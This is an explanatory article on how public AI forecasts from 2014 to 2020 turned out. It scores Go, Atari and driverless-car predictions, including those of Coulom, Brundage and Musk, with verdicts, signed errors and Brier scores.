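# How Public AI Predictions from 2014 to 2020 Turned Out

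## What counts as a dated prediction and how to score it

Between 2014 and 2020 many researchers, executives and authors put public dates on what artificial intelligence (AI) would do next. Some of those dates became famous:

- In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go-playing programs of the day, guessed that a machine would need "maybe ten years" to beat a top player of the board game without a handicap.
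- In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, a remark that The New Republic quotes.
- In April 2019 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would have more than a million "robotaxis" on the road in 2020, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk predicts Tesla will have "robotaxis" on the road next year* (2019).

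All of these dates have passed. A program beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, eight years earlier than Coulom guessed. Radiologists still have jobs, and Tesla had no robotaxis in 2020. Who got such dates right, and whether their way of reasoning helped, depends largely on which statements count as predictions and what counts as the event having happened.

### What AI could do between 2014 and 2020

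A forecast that is bold in one year can be timid a few years later, so it helps to know what machines could do when it was made. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, list the games computers had mastered: noughts and crosses in 1952, checkers in 1994, chess in 1997, Jeopardy in 2011, and dozens of Atari games in 2014, which a program from their company, DeepMind, learned from raw pixels. Programs played chess, checkers and Othello by searching through many possible moves and scoring the resulting positions, but this method had not worked for Go, as IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* explained in 2014. Before DeepMind's AlphaGo, no program had beaten a Go professional under regular tournament conditions, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*. Image recognition was improving fast thanks to deep learning, which trains large neural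 networks on many examples. By 2015 the best programs made fewer mistakes than a human tester on a standard set of photographs.

AI was much weaker in other areas. In 2014 no program could write a coherent page on a topic of the user's choosing. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 could write a few passable paragraphs in 2019, and its successor GPT-3 could write short articles and simple code in 2020 but still made mistakes on long sums. Cars could drive themselves on public roads if a human sat ready to take over. The roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out in January 2018 that Ernst Dickmanns's team in Munich had covered 20 kilometres of freeway that way in 1987. Cars with nobody in them had appeared on the roads of Phoenix only a few weeks before he wrote. So in 2014 it seemed sensible to expect a ten-year wait for Go, while driverless taxis seemed to need only the final improvements to a technology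 that nearly worked.

### Which statements count

A dated prediction is a statement that an event will, or will not, happen by a specified year. It qualifies if a named person or group made it in a public source between 2014 and 2020, and if an outsider can check whether the event happened.

The public source matters because famous predictions become less accurate as they are retold. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), then at the funder Open Philanthropy, tracked down the originals of many early ones. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. But in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work and face-to-face services, which makes his forecast much more moderate than the usual quotation. A 1970 article in Life magazine included a more extreme prediction, that a machine with average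 human intelligence would exist in three to eight years. The journalist attributed it to Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, who denied saying it.

Requiring predictions to be checkable excludes many of them. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) looked at the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found many of them too vague to judge. A 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would be at 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is hard to judge without a measure of reliability. Another 1964 forecast was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" in 2000, but it's unclear whether a program that passed IQ tests and did nothing else would qualify.

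Advice doesn't count either. Hinton also said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates the prediction behind that remark (AI will take over the diagnostic task) from the advice itself, which depends on many things outside Hinton's expertise.

### Capability claims and deployment claims

A capability claim is a prediction about what a system will be able to do, such as "A program will read chest scans more accurately than a radiologist by 2021." A deployment claim is a prediction about how widely people will use a system, or how that use will change jobs and habits, such as "Hospitals will employ half as many radiologists by 2021." The second prediction could be wrong even if the program worked perfectly.

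*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, divides deployment further, into when a capability enters widely used products and when it measurably affects things like productivity and the labour market. In the study's example, a researcher predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right, even though they seem to disagree.

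The gap between capability and deployment can be very long, and it varies too much for a forecaster to get a deployment date by adding a fixed number of years to a capability date. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories in which electricity raised productivity across the sector two to four decades after manufacturers began adopting it. Brooks gives the example of IPv6, a new addressing scheme for the internet that engineers had defined by 1996 because the old scheme was going to run out of addresses. Although there was no technical obstacle to adopting it, at the end of 2017 it still carried only between 2% and 20% or so of traffic, depending on the category. Brooks admits that his own rules of thumb would have had it universal by about 2010. By contrast, Sarma and colleagues note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch.

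### Verdicts

Six verdicts cover the cases:

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Right | The event happened by the deadline, or stayed away as long as the forecaster said it would |
| Too early | The deadline passed without the event: the forecaster expected it too soon |
| Too late | The event came before the forecaster thought it would |
| Half right | The capability arrived on time, but the predicted use or effect did not |
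| Pending | The deadline still lies ahead and the event has not happened |
| Cannot be scored | The wording is too vague, or nobody has the data to check it |

Someone still has to decide, under a stated criterion, whether the event happened. This decision is the resolution of the prediction, and it is harder than it sounds. Brooks dates his forecasts with two labels, NET ("no earlier than") and BY. In 2018 he predicted that driverless taxi services would operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities no earlier than 2028, and he meant cars that need no human help. Waymo, Google's driverless-car company, has remote staff who can give a car commands when it gets stuck. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) counts such services anyway, though not those with a safety driver in a front seat, which makes his forecast easier to refute. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January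 01* (Brooks, 2026) also uses a verdict that works in his favour, "hemming and hawing", for cases where something he thought would take much longer seems to have arrived but people behind the scenes do part of the work. Both choices are defensible, but they show that a forecaster who grades himself has discretion even when the wording and dates were fixed eight years earlier.

A NET prediction can also never be wrong by being too optimistic. Brooks now thinks his 2018 dates for people on Mars were "wildly optimistic", but he expects to mark them as not wrong, because he said only that the landings would come no earlier than 2032 and 2036.

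Giving partial credit also changes the totals. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field that grades its own year-ahead predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025. That is 48% counting only full hits, or 57% with half credit for partial ones. The futurist Ray Kurzweil is often credited with 86% accuracy, a figure Luu questions. It counts 115 of 147 predictions as correct, plus another 12 that were off by a year or two. Without those 12, the figure is 78%. Under the six verdicts above, a prediction that narrowly misses its date is a miss, and "half right" applies only when the capability arrived but the deployment did not.

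### Signed error, calibration and the Brier score

The signed error measures both the size and direction of a miss. It is the year the event happened minus the year predicted, so it is positive if the forecaster expected the event too soon and negative if too late. Coulom's ten-year prediction pointed to 2024, but the event happened in 2016, so his signed error is −8 years.

If a predicted event hasn't happened yet, we can calculate only a minimum for the forecast's signed error. If someone predicted 2020 and the event still hasn't happened by December 2026, the error is at least six years and growing. Leaving such cases out of an average would remove the most over-optimistic forecasters. Distant dates have the opposite problem. We can already know that a forecast for 2060 was too late, if the event has happened, but we can't yet know that it was too early.

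None of this accounts for how sure the forecaster was. In Muehlhauser's example, a forecaster gets half of a set of predictions right, which is a fine result if they gave each one a 50% chance but a terrible one if they gave each one 90%. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely should happen about 70% of the time. Measuring calibration takes a fair number of forecasts, and a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated but useless, for instance by predicting coin flips at 50%.

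The Brier score for a forecast of a yes-or-no event is (f − o)², where f is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*). The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores, and lower is better.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that driverless taxis will arrive by 2020. The forecast scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if they don't arrive and (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if they do, and lower scores are better. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way, so anyone who averages above 0.25 would have done better by always saying 50%. A forecaster who always says 90% must be right more than 70% of the time to average below 0.25.

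Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose someone believes an event is 70% likely. Forecasting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Forecasting 100% gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse. If the score were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, forecasting 70% would give an expected score of 0.42 and forecasting 100% would give only 0.30, so the forecaster would do best by exaggerating.

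A forecaster can also get a good Brier score by answering easy questions. Muehlhauser's example is a forecast that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years. One could correct for this by comparing each forecaster with a naive baseline, such as a poll of educated people or a straight line through past data, but nobody collected such a baseline for most old forecasts.

Quotations from interviews and stage appearances pose a more basic problem because they rarely include a probability. A missed "by 2020" prediction gets a Brier score of 1 if the speaker meant certainty but about 0.26 if the speaker meant 51%, and the words fit both readings. Musk said that he felt "very confident", which could mean 80% (a score of 0.64) or 99% (0.98). Hinton said five years and then added that it might be ten, so he set two deadlines, 2021 and 2026, without giving a probability for either.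 For statements like these, a verdict and a signed error are about as much as anyone can fairly calculate. Brier scores are for surveys, models and tournaments that recorded probabilities.

### Five ways of arriving at a date

Forecasters in these years mostly reached their dates by one of five routes.

1. Hardware extrapolation projects when enough computing power will exist or be affordable. Example: estimate how much computing the human brain does, then find the year in which a research budget will buy that much.
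2. Trend extrapolation extends past scores on the task itself. Example: Kučinskas and colleagues fit a straight line to the scores of language models on a forecasting test and get May 2027 as the date when the models will match the best human forecasters.
3. Argument from precedent goes by how long similar technologies or earlier AI methods took. Example: IPv6 had barely spread after twenty years, so driverless cars will spread slowly too.
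4. Expert intuition is a specialist's judgement without a stated model. Example: Coulom's "maybe ten years".
5. A company target is a product date announced by the firm that intends to meet it and stated as a forecast. Example: Musk's robotaxis.

Forecasting methods can be hard to tell apart. Brooks argues from precedent, but he also credits his 42 years of watching AI and robotics by 2018, which sounds a lot like expert intuition. Musk pointed to a new chip in every Tesla, but he gave no calculation of how much computing a driverless car needs, so his forecast isn't hardware extrapolation. It is sensible to classify a forecast by the reasons the forecaster gave publicly at the time. Even a calculation involves choices that can shift the answer. Kučinskas and colleagues first got March 2027 by extending a straight line, but rescaling the Brier score moved the date by two months, because a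 line that is straight on one scale is curved on the other.

Company targets deserve some extra suspicion. Muehlhauser found that long-range forecasters usually had weak or unclear incentives to be accurate, and an executive may also have strong incentives to make exciting predictions. Musk, for example, was speaking at an event for investors, and Tesla's shares had fallen 21% so far that year, according to CBS News.

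### Why lists of failed predictions mostly contain optimists

Collections of bad AI predictions are popular but give a lopsided picture. Keenable's *Counted statement by statement, the missed-deadline record grows to 44 claims* lists 44 statements by 30 people, made between 1950 and 2025, and classes only two as too pessimistic. A statement gets onto the list only if it had a deadline that has passed, and optimists are the people who set deadlines, so the count doesn't show that people who predict AI are nearly always too optimistic. Someone who says "not for decades" gives no date on which to check the prediction, and someone who says "never" is even less likely to be checked. If the event does happen, the news is about the event, and few people go back to look for those who had ruled it out.

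Keenable counts Brooks as one of its two pessimists, saying he predicted that the deep-learning era would end by 2020. He could be held to a prediction because he had given it a BY date. But he wrote that the popular press would start running stories saying the era was over, which is a different event and could happen much more easily.

Pessimistic views of AI progress often have no named author. According to Scientific American's article, the expectation before AlphaGo was that a win over a professional was at least a decade away, but the article doesn't name anyone who held that view. Few people would sign and date a prediction that was so widely shared. *Futurism's Track Record* reports an impression, from reading many old forecasts, that educated opinion almost always badly underestimates what will become feasible, while futurists judge feasibility better but tend to expect things too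 soon. If that is right, underestimating what will become feasible is the most common error about AI and also the one least likely to appear in a list of dated predictions.

Muehlhauser complains that both sides cherry-pick. People who think long-range forecasting works cite a few prescient examples, while those who think it hopeless cite a few failures. Choosing the forecasters before looking at the results avoids this. Holden Karnofsky did so in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, asking the firm Arb Research to check the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, science fiction writers whose fame doesn't rest on having been right. This precaution is only partly possible for predictions from 2014 to 2020, because the statements people still quote tend to be the ones that went spectacularly wrong.

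## Go and Atari: forecasts of game-playing programs, 2014 to 2016

In March 2014, Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone beat the Japanese grandmaster Norimoto Yoda, but only with a head start of four stones. After the win, Coulom gave his ten-year guess to the magazine Wired (Irpan, 2016).

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) reached a similar date in *Superintelligence* by extrapolating a trend, whereas Coulom had relied on expert intuition. Bostrom wrote that the Zen series of programs had reached 6 dan, the rank of a very strong amateur, in fast games as of 2012. Programs had been gaining about one dan a year, and he wrote that if this continued, "they might beat the human world champion in about a decade".

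### The trend they could see

Go programs owed their progress to a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, Go*, describe how it worked in programs like their own, Fuego:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the tree of moves it has already examined to a position at the edge.
2. From there it plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends.
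3. It notes who won and updates the winning percentage of every move on the path.
4. It adds a position to the tree and starts again, giving more of its time to promising moves.

If a program wins 73% of random games after move A but only 54% after move B, A looks better. The program needs hardly any knowledge of Go, and a faster computer can play more random games.

The Go program Zen rose from 1 dan in 2009 to 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012 on KGS, a server where people and programs play Go, according to a post by the programmer Chris Ball reproduced in *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go* (Leitl, 2012). Ball also describes a $1,000 bet by John Tromp, an amateur player, that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. Tromp won the bet by beating one program 4–0 in 2010, then lost 3–1 to Zen in January 2012.

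Games against professionals looked less promising. Wikipedia's *Computer Go* lists wins over top professionals with a four-stone handicap by Zen in 2012 and Crazy Stone in 2013. Crazy Stone again needed four stones to beat Yoda in 2014, so on this measure programs had made no visible progress in two years. Schaeffer and colleagues also thought progress had slowed. They believed programs would "eventually" match human grandmasters but gave no date, so their forecast cannot be scored.

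This evidence allowed a wide range of forecasts. A handicap stone is worth roughly one amateur rank, so someone who assumed that programs would gain one rank a year from 2012, when the gap was four stones, would have predicted that it would close in 2016. Someone who looked only at the handicaps from 2012 to 2014 would have found no trend, and ten years would have seemed a reasonable guess.

### AlphaGo's matches and the signed errors

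DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015, though the company didn't announce it until 27 January 2016. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie 3–0. Ke Jie was then top of the world rankings, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*.

Lee Sedol's defeat, not Fan Hui's, settles a forecast about the best players, because Fan was a 2-dan professional on a scale that goes up to 9. Bostrom wrote "world champion", which arguably fits Ke Jie better, and the decade in his forecast could start in 2012, the date of his data, or in 2014, when his book came out. The table gives the signed error under each reading. It also includes a 2011 forecast by Hiroshi Yamashita, who extended the trend in computer Go and expected superhuman play in four years.

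| Forecast | Year predicted | Error if Lee Sedol counts (2016) | Error if Ke Jie counts (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coulom | 2024 | −8 | −7 |
| Bostrom, counting from 2014 | 2024 | −8 | −7 |
| Bostrom, counting from 2012 | 2022 | −6 | −5 |
| Yamashita | 2015 | +1 | +2 |

Coulom's forecast was too late, however it is interpreted. Bostrom's was conditional on programs continuing to gain one dan a year, which they didn't, so it wasn't false. But anyone who planned around his date would have been at least five years late.

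It is unclear whether Coulom and Bostrom were typical. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes beating a professional as a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away". In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage objected that he knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on the question. In early 2015 he had asked Michael Bowling, whose program essentially solved a form of poker, and Bowling had said five years at most. Bowling was right, but Brundage published his answer only after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, so it doesn't count as a public prediction.

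### What broke the trend

In December 2014, seven months after Coulom's estimate appeared, two groups reported a new method, in which neural networks learned to choose Go moves from experts' games. American Go E-Journal's *Scottish Neural Network Takes Computer Go to Next Level* (2014) described the work of one group, at Edinburgh. The other group included DeepMind researchers and concluded that such networks and Monte Carlo tree search "may be combined effectively", as quoted in *Neural networks trained on expert Go games*. Based on the second result, Brundage predicted on Twitter in January 2015 that DeepMind would probably make "some big progress on Go" that year or the next. His wording was vague, but he relied on the right evidence, since the programs' ranks up to 2014 gave no sign of the coming progress.

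AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two kinds of network. A policy network proposes moves, so the search can ignore most of the board. A value network estimates who is winning from the position, so the program no longer depends only on games played out to the end. According to Silver and Hassabis, DeepMind trained its networks on 30 million moves by human experts until they could predict the human's move 57% of the time, against a previous record of 44%. AlphaGo then improved by playing against itself. Without any search, the networks played about as well as the best Monte Carlo programs.

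DeepMind used far more computing power than earlier Go programs had. The version that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 176 graphics processors (GPUs), according to Wikipedia. Brundage could find no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs, although one from Facebook used 64 GPUs. He argued that hardware explained much of the apparent jump in playing strength. On 48 CPUs and a single GPU, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen. Adding processors raised its Elo rating from about 2200 to well over 3000, the difference between an amateur and a professional. (A player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about three games in four.) DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, many more than had worked on earlier Go programs.

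The progress of other programs suggests that the networks mattered more than the size of DeepMind's cluster. Zen's developers were already adding neural networks by January 2016. In July 2017 Zen won both of its even games against Chou Chun-hsun, a 9-dan professional, according to computer-go.info. But Zen's developers could read DeepMind's paper, so their success doesn't show how long they would have taken without it.

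### Brundage's Atari forecasts

Brundage also forecast scores on Atari video games, where he extended a trend by months instead of a decade. He did it in four steps:

1. He took a standard measure, on which 0% is random play and 100% is the score of a professional game tester. A learning program trains separately on each of about 50 games, and the median of its scores is its result.
2. In April 2016 he plotted the best published medians against their dates.
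3. He drew a straight line and an exponential curve through the points and extended both.
4. He assumed that the truth would lie between them, and in May predicted a median of 190–250% by the end of the year.

He gave no probability for this range. In January 2017 he judged it about right, because two new DeepMind results lay near its bottom and top. But in a later review he put the best median of 2016 at about 150%, or about 250% if researchers were allowed to tune the program's settings for each game. Without such tuning, his forecast was too high.

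Brundage attached probabilities to his forecasts for 2017. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) reviewed each one with help from two specialists, Marc Bellemare on Atari and Sebastian Ruder on transfer learning (using what a program has learned on one task to help with another). The last column below gives each forecast's Brier score.

| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Probability | Result | Brier score |
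|---|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score of 300–500% | 80% | True | 0.04 |
| Best median Atari score of 400–500% | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| Best mean Atari score of 1,500–4,000% | 60% | True | 0.16 |
| Over 120% on Montezuma's Revenge, an especially hard Atari game | 70% | False | 0.49 |
| A program matches A3C, a 2016 Atari program, with 5% of the data | 70% | True | 0.09 |
| Mean and median over 120% in Labyrinth, DeepMind's 3D test environment | 60% | True | 0.16 |
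| A "really impressive" result in transfer learning | 70% | False | 0.49 |
| Better-than-human speech recognition on most benchmarks | 60% | False | 0.36 |
| No human defeats a version of AlphaGo like the one that played Lee Sedol | 90% | True | 0.01 |
| Deep learning in one of the top three programs at the annual StarCraft contest | 60% | False | 0.36 |
| No human-level AI | 95% | True | 0.0025 |

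He had also given a 50% chance that a program would beat a professional at the strategy game StarCraft by the end of 2018. That forecast was still unresolved when he wrote, so he left it out of his total.

Brundage calculated an average score of 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 he would have got by giving every forecast a 50% probability. But his sum has twelve terms and seems to include a side prediction about transfer learning that he had decided not to count. The eleven forecasts in the table average 0.21.

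He judged his own forecasts fairly strictly. On a looser reading of his words, he could have counted the StarCraft forecast as correct, because the fourth-placed program used deep learning. He expected too much progress in all four of his misses, but this is weaker evidence of optimism than it seems, because a forecast of "over 120%" can be wrong only by being too high. He attributed the misses on speech recognition and Montezuma's Revenge to trusting a few optimistic experts.

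He also concluded that his forecasts from quantitative trends had done better than those from expert opinion or gut feeling. The scores appear to support this. The three Atari forecasts he made by extending a curve average 0.12, while the other eight forecasts average about 0.25, no better than a coin flip. But three forecasts are very few, and the two about the median are nearly the same, since a single result settled both.

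A system called Ape-X, which used a lot of computing power, achieved that result, a median of 434%. The best result Brundage knew of with resources similar to those of 2016 was 223%, well short of 300%. Bellemare thought that all three curve-based forecasts would have failed in a comparison at equal computing power. They would then average 0.45 instead of 0.12, and the whole set would average 0.30, worse than always saying 50%. Brundage didn't mention computing power in his forecasts, so marking them as true is fair. Still, he correctly predicted only how high scores would go when researchers could spend more on computing, and he had not forecast that spending separately.

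Extending a curve worked for Atari but not for Go. One difference is that the Atari forecast covered a year and the Go forecast ten, and much less can change in a year. Another is that new Atari records came from a succession of new algorithms, so the curve already reflected steady improvements in method. The Go trend after 2009 came almost entirely from refining one method, so it could not show what would happen once somebody replaced that method. Two games are too few to tell which difference mattered more.

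Yamashita extrapolated a Go trend over four years and missed by only one year. Brundage points out that progress then slowed, and that Yamashita would probably have predicted a later date if he had repeated the exercise in early 2015. An unexpected slowdown and an unexpected new method roughly cancelled out, so his accuracy looks more like luck than a reason to trust such extrapolations over several years.

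## Driverless cars: the deadlines set by company executives

Most public predictions of when driverless cars would arrive came from the companies trying to build them, and nearly all of these were too early. A few of the vaguer ones may have come true, depending on how much human help a car can have and still count as driverless.

SAE International, an association of engineers, sorts cars into six levels of automation, from 0 to 5. Whether an executive's prediction came true often depends on which level they had in mind:

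- At Level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time.
- At Level 4 the car does all the driving and acts as its own backup if something goes wrong, but it may work only in certain areas or weather.
- At Level 5 it can drive anywhere, in any conditions.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Ford autonomous cars could be available to the public. Eventually* puts Tesla's Autopilot at Level 2. Tesla's more advanced package, sold as "Full Self-Driving", was still at Level 2 in 2024. A Level 2 car needs an attentive person at the wheel, so it can't be a driverless taxi, although a passenger might not notice any difference between Level 2 and Level 4 on a trip where nothing goes wrong. According to Brooks, nobody claimed to have a Level 5 car as of January 2026.

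### What the executives promised

| Who | When | Prediction | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, Google | March 2015 | His 11-year-old son won't need to take a driving test | Late 2019 | Too early |
| Chris Urmson, Google | March 2015 | Google's self-driving technology is on the market | 2020 | Right, if a small taxi service counts |
| Wang Jin, Baidu | 2015 | Chinese consumers can buy driverless cars from Baidu | 2020 | Too early |
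| Andrew Ng, Baidu | January 2016 | Large numbers of self-driving cars are on the road | Early 2019 | Too early |
| Mark Fields, Ford | August 2016 | A "high-volume, fully autonomous" Ford carries ride-sharing passengers | 2021 | Too early |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | September 2016 | A "fully autonomous fleet" provides most Lyft rides | September 2021 | Too early |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | September 2016 | Private car ownership will "all-but end in major U.S. cities" | 2025 | Too early |
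| General Motors | November 2017 | "Commercial launch at scale" in big cities, with no backup driver | 2019 | Too early |

The most sweeping of these came from Lyft, a ride-hailing company. In *Lyft Co-Founder*, its co-founder John Zimmer argued that most people in cities would stop using their own cars once driverless taxis were cheaper. He pointed out that owning a car cost the average American $9,000 a year. Young people were also losing interest in cars, and the share of 16-year-olds with a driving licence had fallen from 46% in 1983 to 24% when he wrote.

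This argument is about what people would want if driverless taxis existed. He said much less about why they would exist by 2021. Engadget's *Lyft expects self-driving cars to handle most rides in 5 years* (2016) noted that he didn't explain exactly how Lyft would get there so fast. He did sketch some stages, with cars on fixed routes from 2017, cars on flexible routes at under 25 miles per hour from 2018, and full autonomy after that. His dates also assumed that regulators would move as quickly as engineers, as Kokalitcheva (2016) pointed out in *Lyft’s President Says Car Ownership Will ‘All But End’ in U.S. Cities*. In August 2025 Waymo, the largest American operator, had roughly 1,800 cars in five cities, by an estimate that Brooks reproduces, which is far too few to replace the private cars of even one of those cities.

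In February 2015, Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, expected someone to sell fully autonomous cars within five years but was reluctant to say that Ford would. In August 2016, Ford said in a press release that it intended to have a Level 4 vehicle in commercial operation in 2021, and Fields said the car would have no steering wheel or pedals. MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car* quotes him as saying that people would have called a car company's chief executive "crazy or nuts or both" for announcing this five or ten years earlier. In April 2019 his successor, Jim Hackett, said, "We overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles", according to a New York Times report reproduced by The Lowdown Blog (2019).

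General Motors (GM) set the shortest deadline. In November 2017 it told investors that it would launch self-driving vehicles without human backup drivers in 2019, according to the Associated Press' *GM to launch self driving vehicles in big US cities in 2019*. Its president, Dan Ammann, said GM would be ready "if we continue on our current rate of change", as quoted in The Drive's *GM Wants to Launch a Full-Scale Autonomous Ride-Sharing Service in 2019*. An outsider could not have checked this apparent trend extrapolation, because the remark neither gave the rate nor defined what counted as ready.

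Emerj reports that GM put off the launch in 2019 because it needed more testing. According to Brooks, its subsidiary Cruise eventually became the first company to run a regular driverless service in the downtown of a major American city, San Francisco. Then one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. GM suspended Cruise's operations in late 2023 and closed it down in December 2024.

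Wang Jin of Baidu, the Chinese search company, predicted that driverless cars would be on sale by 2020, according to Gizmodo Australia. Andrew Ng, then Baidu's chief scientist, expected a large number of them on the road within three years and mass production in full swing by 2021, according to *Autonomous car forecasts*, a Driverless Future web page that collected such statements.

Google's case is harder to score. Urmson, who ran the self-driving project that later became Waymo, told the TED conference in March 2015 that his eldest son would be old enough for a driving test in late 2019. He said his team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen", according to BBC's *TED 2015* (2015). 9to5Google's *Google aiming to have its self-driving car on the market by 2020* based its 2020 deadline on the same talk. In late 2019, Waymo was carrying a restricted group of customers without a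 driver in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, but a teenager almost anywhere else still needed a licence.

But in October 2020 Waymo opened the Chandler service to the public. If a taxi ride counts as a product on the market, Google met its 2020 target, though on a tiny scale. Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, says that Waymo was aiming for 100 rides a week by the end of 2020. He refused to call the service driverless, because remote employees watched over the cars. Google certainly missed an earlier target. In 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin promised driverless cars on the market by 2018, but at the end of 2018 every taxi service of this kind still had a safety driver on board.

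Some people in the industry were more cautious. Parts suppliers, except Mobileye and Delphi, mostly gave later dates than the carmakers they sold to, according to The Truth About Cars' *Suppliers Say Automakers Are Just Guessing the Timeline for Self-Driving Cars* (2017). In 2017 Honda promised a Level 3 car by 2020, meaning one that drives itself in some conditions but can ask the driver to take over. Honda released it in March 2021, three months late. Honda had promised much less than Ford or GM, though Gizmodo Australia congratulates it on the release.

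### Elon Musk's record

Musk gave dates for self-driving Teslas in at least seventeen public statements between June 2014 and July 2020. The table shows the time from each statement to the end of the period he named, leaving out the extra time he sometimes allowed for regulators.

| Year | What he predicted | Months until the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Highway trips without touching the controls; 90% of miles on autopilot; sleeping while the car drives | 12; 14; 72 |
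| 2015 | Full autonomy, in two separate statements | 36; 24 |
| 2016 | Summoning a car from across the country; complete autonomy; a coast-to-coast drive without a touch | 24; 24; 14 |
| 2017 | The coast-to-coast drive; sleeping at the wheel | 8; 24 |
| 2018 | The coast-to-coast drive; self-driving in "all modes"; general full self-driving | 6; 21; 13 |
| 2019 | "Feature complete" self-driving; over a million robotaxis | 10; 20 |
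| 2020 | Robotaxis; the basic functions of Level 5 | 8; 5 |

Of these seventeen predictions, sixteen failed and one came partly true. The partly true one was Musk's, in October 2014, that a Tesla would be able to drive 90% of its miles on autopilot the next year, and certainly its highway miles. Tesla released Autopilot for highways in October 2015, but the driver still had to pay attention.

The median deadline was 14 months after the statement, falling from 24 months for statements made in 2014 to 2016 to 10 months for those made in 2017 to 2020. The time left until a correct date falls by one month every month, but from 2017 onwards the deadline moved back about as fast as time passed. In December 2015, Musk thought complete autonomy was about two years away. In July 2020, he thought the basic functions would be ready in five months, and in 2021, 2022 and 2023 he again expected full self-driving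 by the end of the current year.

Elon Musk's most famous prediction, in April 2019, was that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road "next year for sure". It was wrong. If "for sure" means 95%, the prediction's Brier score, where lower is better, is (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. A correct forecast at 95% scores 0.0025, so this one miss adds as much to a forecaster's total score as 361 correct forecasts.

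An outsider who knew nothing about cars could have made a far better forecast from Musk's record. When he spoke in April 2019, nine of his seventeen predictions had fallen due, and eight of those had failed. Giving the robotaxis the same one-in-nine chance of success would have scored 0.012. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in Chinese AI companies, was even more confident that they would not arrive on time. He offered to eat the robotaxis if a million of them were working in 2020, and Brooks agreed to join him.

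It would be unfair to count seventeen separate errors, though, because most of the statements concern the same event and largely repeat one mistaken belief. Musk also didn't always sound certain. In 2016 he called the coast-to-coast drive a "goal" that he felt "pretty good" about, which might mean 60% or 70%. But by February 2019 he was saying that he was certain of "feature complete" self-driving and that it was "not a question mark".

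### Rodney Brooks's snapshot of industry promises

Musk was an extreme case of a general pattern. Through 2017 carmakers, software developers and ride-hailing firms were predicting self-driving cars by 2022 at the latest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). Brooks collected such predictions on a slide for his talks, based on Driverless Future's list as of 27 March 2017, and has marked the slide every year since. In January 2026 he wrote that eighteen of its twenty predictions had reached their deadlines and that none had come true, even late.

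Brooks counted 21 predictions on the slide in 2021 and 23 in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022). The difference hardly matters if none of the predictions succeeded, but that is open to question, because when he wrote, Waymo was carrying paying passengers in five cities with nobody in the driving seat.

Brooks had a reason for not counting Waymo. In 2017, he says, everyone understood a self-driving car to be one that needed no further human control once it had a destination, and Waymo's cars call on remote staff when they get stuck. But he did accept such services when he graded his own fifty-city forecast later in 2026. If we apply that rule to the industry as well, at least three predictions on Driverless Future's list look right:

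- In October 2012 Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, expected driverless cars to be available within ten years.
- In February 2016 Raj Nair, Ford's head of product development, expected Level 4 vehicles to reach the market by 2020.
- In May 2016 Richard Holman, GM's head of foresight, said that most people in the industry expected self-driving cars on the road by 2020 or sooner.

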